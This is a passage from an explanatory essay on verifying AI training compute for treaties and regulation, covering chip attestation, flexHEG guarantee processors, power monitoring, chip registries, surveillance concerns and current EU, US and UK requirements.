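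A TPM alone can't guarantee that the set of certificates is complete. It can store a counter that software can increase but not decrease. Measured software could use the counter to number each record, so a missing number would reveal a deleted record. But the developer could boot other software that trains a model without increasing the counter. Measured boot would record the change inside the TPM, but the verifier would see it only by requesting a quote before the next reboot.

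Baker and colleagues therefore rely on secure boot, which blocks unapproved system software from starting. The developer must not be able to switch it off unnoticed. The approved software could keep a protected count of certificates and report it to the verifier with a fresh nonce. Chips would also have to check that the other chips in their cluster run the same software. Otherwise, a developer could add chips that issue no certificates.

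Accounting for chip-hours also makes stolen keys less useful. One stolen key is enough to forge the record of a single run. But if certificates name individual chips and the inspector rejects overlapping ones, a forged certificate can account for at most the 720 hours its chip could run in a month. Hiding 360,000 chip-hours this way would take the keys of 500 chips.

A developer could still hide training inside a declared job. It might disguise the weights of a forbidden model as the output of a physics simulation, or add unnecessary steps to the declared code to make a short job appear long. Baker and colleagues list detecting disguised weights and data as an open research problem. They also think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

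### A second processor beside each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the checking from the AI chip. In the design, called flexHEG, a small "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the outside world. Both would be inside a tamper-proof enclosure that would erase the signing keys if someone tried to open it. The paper cites AICert's launch article as an example of an early private effort towards this kind of verification.

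Each guarantee processor would issue receipts for the work its chip did. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model, their processors could combine the receipts to state that the model took X + Y + Z operations, or only that the total was below a limit. Adding up all the receipts from a data centre would support negative claims, such as that no run exceeded the limit. The processor could also certify that a chip was idle, which matters because no data centre keeps every chip busy all the time.

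Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version can work, but they expect high physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years. Early versions may have to compromise on both. They also describe a way around limits on model size. A developer could train ten separate networks with 9 × 10^23 operations each, for a total of 9 × 10^24, and send each question to whichever network handles it best. Each network would be below a limit of 10^24. They expect the combined system to perform worse than one large network trained with the same computation, and suggest setting the limit lower to allow for this method.

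### Measuring a data centre from outside

An inspector who distrusts the chips could measure their electricity use instead, but power readings are weak evidence on their own. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. Based on measurements from Nvidia A100 GPUs, the worst case was 1.16, so the hidden work could exceed the entire declared capacity. A schedule designed to use the same energy as the declared work could hide at least 0.41 of that capacity.

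When the verifier could impose further restrictions, including rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, the fraction fell to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to the 10,000-chip example, power readings would still leave room for about 425,000 chip-hours of work, slightly more than the gap left by records with 95% coverage.

Devices on the network cables could give more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on this approach and aims to let an operator prove that a cluster ran no undeclared workloads. But Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the devices would have to record samples or analyse the traffic as it passes.

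### Chips that nobody declared

If the developer in the example has 10,500 chips and declares 10,000, its accounts can balance while the other 500 provide 360,000 chip-hours a month. The count of chips therefore has to be at least as accurate as the records.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a developer could do forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster, then use what it learned in a large declared training run on monitored chips. An inspector who checked only the size of the declared run would miss this, so the paper suggests also reviewing monitored runs for new methods.

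In *Part III* of the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose tracking chips from the factory onward, using a registry of factories, AI chips and data centres. This is feasible partly because few factories make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023, according to Ansari). Existing chips are harder to trace, and a state could stockpile them or make new ones in secret.

Aarne and Petrie also want inspectors to take apart about one in every thousand finished devices to look for hidden changes. If a factory had altered 500 devices, inspectors would have about a 39% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999^500). With 1,000 altered devices, the chance would be 63%. Because sampling at this rate is too weak on its own, they add other safeguards, such as monitoring factories and assigning devices to buyers at random.

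Small chips may matter too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce international AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer GPUs could be used for violations. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Inspectors could not find such a network by looking for a large building.

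### From commercial attestation to treaty inspection

Commercial attestation is designed for customers who trust the chipmaker. A Chinese inspector examining an American data centre would have little reason to accept Nvidia's certificates and reference values, and an American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei chips in China. Baker and colleagues assume that a government could make the chip designer, the factory, the cloud company and the user all cooperate against the inspector.

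The inspector would then have to check the chip itself. Baker and colleagues describe removing a sample chip's layers one at a time, scanning them with an electron microscope and comparing the circuits with the published design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could instead each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would shut down if the two processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a backdoor that was only in its own processor.

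Ansari argues that AI inspectors could rely on tampering leaving traces, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, so the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break. Ansari also considers it implausible that even a state would edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That is reasonable for laboratory attacks, but a software attack such as BadFuse would be much easier to repeat on thousands of machines. Ansari regards a backdoor added during design or manufacture as the more serious threat from states.

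Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI hardware by how close they are to use. Cloud billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection are ready now, at least in basic forms. Attested training workloads, proofs of training and flexHEGs still require research, although a treaty would need them most. The ratings are one author's reading of the literature. They also rest partly on the claim that protected GPUs can't yet work together, but by April 2026 Nvidia already offered a protected mode for eight-GPU servers.

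Ansari estimates that the most important mechanisms will take six to eight years or more to come into wide use. That still seems plausible, since most of the time is for designing new chips and replacing old ones. Counting from April 2026, the mechanisms would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, chip production will have spread too widely by about 2032 for a few countries to impose such hardware on everyone.

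### Secrecy, surveillance and cost

The best argument for attested records is that they reveal less than the alternatives. Without them, an inspector might have to read a company's code, data and logs, which few governments would let a rival do. With flexHEGs, the inspector could receive a single signed statement that a set of chips had always followed the agreed rules. Baker and colleagues describe a small version of this that already exists for testing models, a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used confidential computing to run safety tests in private.

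The same hardware could become a tool of control. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence, and they acknowledge that such a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They prefer to require several states to approve any rule. They also argue that hardware used only for verification would give states no new power to coerce anyone, because determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. This underestimates how much easier surveillance becomes when a government receives a record of every job and can watch far more people with far less effort.

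Baker and colleagues would limit the system to work that uses thousands of chips for months, which would leave out most universities and small companies. This limit seems sensible, though other methods would have to deal with small-scale misuse. Countries that import their chips have a further objection, because remote licences would give the exporting country power over their computing.

False assurance may be the most serious danger. A government that sees 95% of chip-hours explained might relax its own restrictions, although the other 5%, or a hidden cluster, could be enough for the training run it fears. Ansari warns against laws that require mechanisms nobody has built, because such laws can't be enforced, and would rather governments fund the research first.

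### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act requires documentation but does not require hardware-backed records. Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the type and origin of the data, the training methods, the computation used and the training time. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks.

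The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for supplying false information. The Act thus relies more on the threat of punishment than on technical proof. A provider could use an attested training record to support its documentation, but the Act requires neither such a record nor an account of everything else the provider's chips did.

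Other governments ask for less. Ansari notes that a 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs until another order revoked it in January 2025, and that the UK relies on voluntary testing. According to Ansari, none of the US, the UK and the EU had an independent technical way to check reported training compute or confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

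People inside the companies could do some of this checking sooner than new hardware could. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines US legislation that includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier called for such evaluators to have employee-like access, and says Anthropic has begun working with them. An evaluator with that access might notice a cluster that is always busy but missing from the records. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need little new technology. They warn, however, that a determined government could restrict a secret project to loyal staff.
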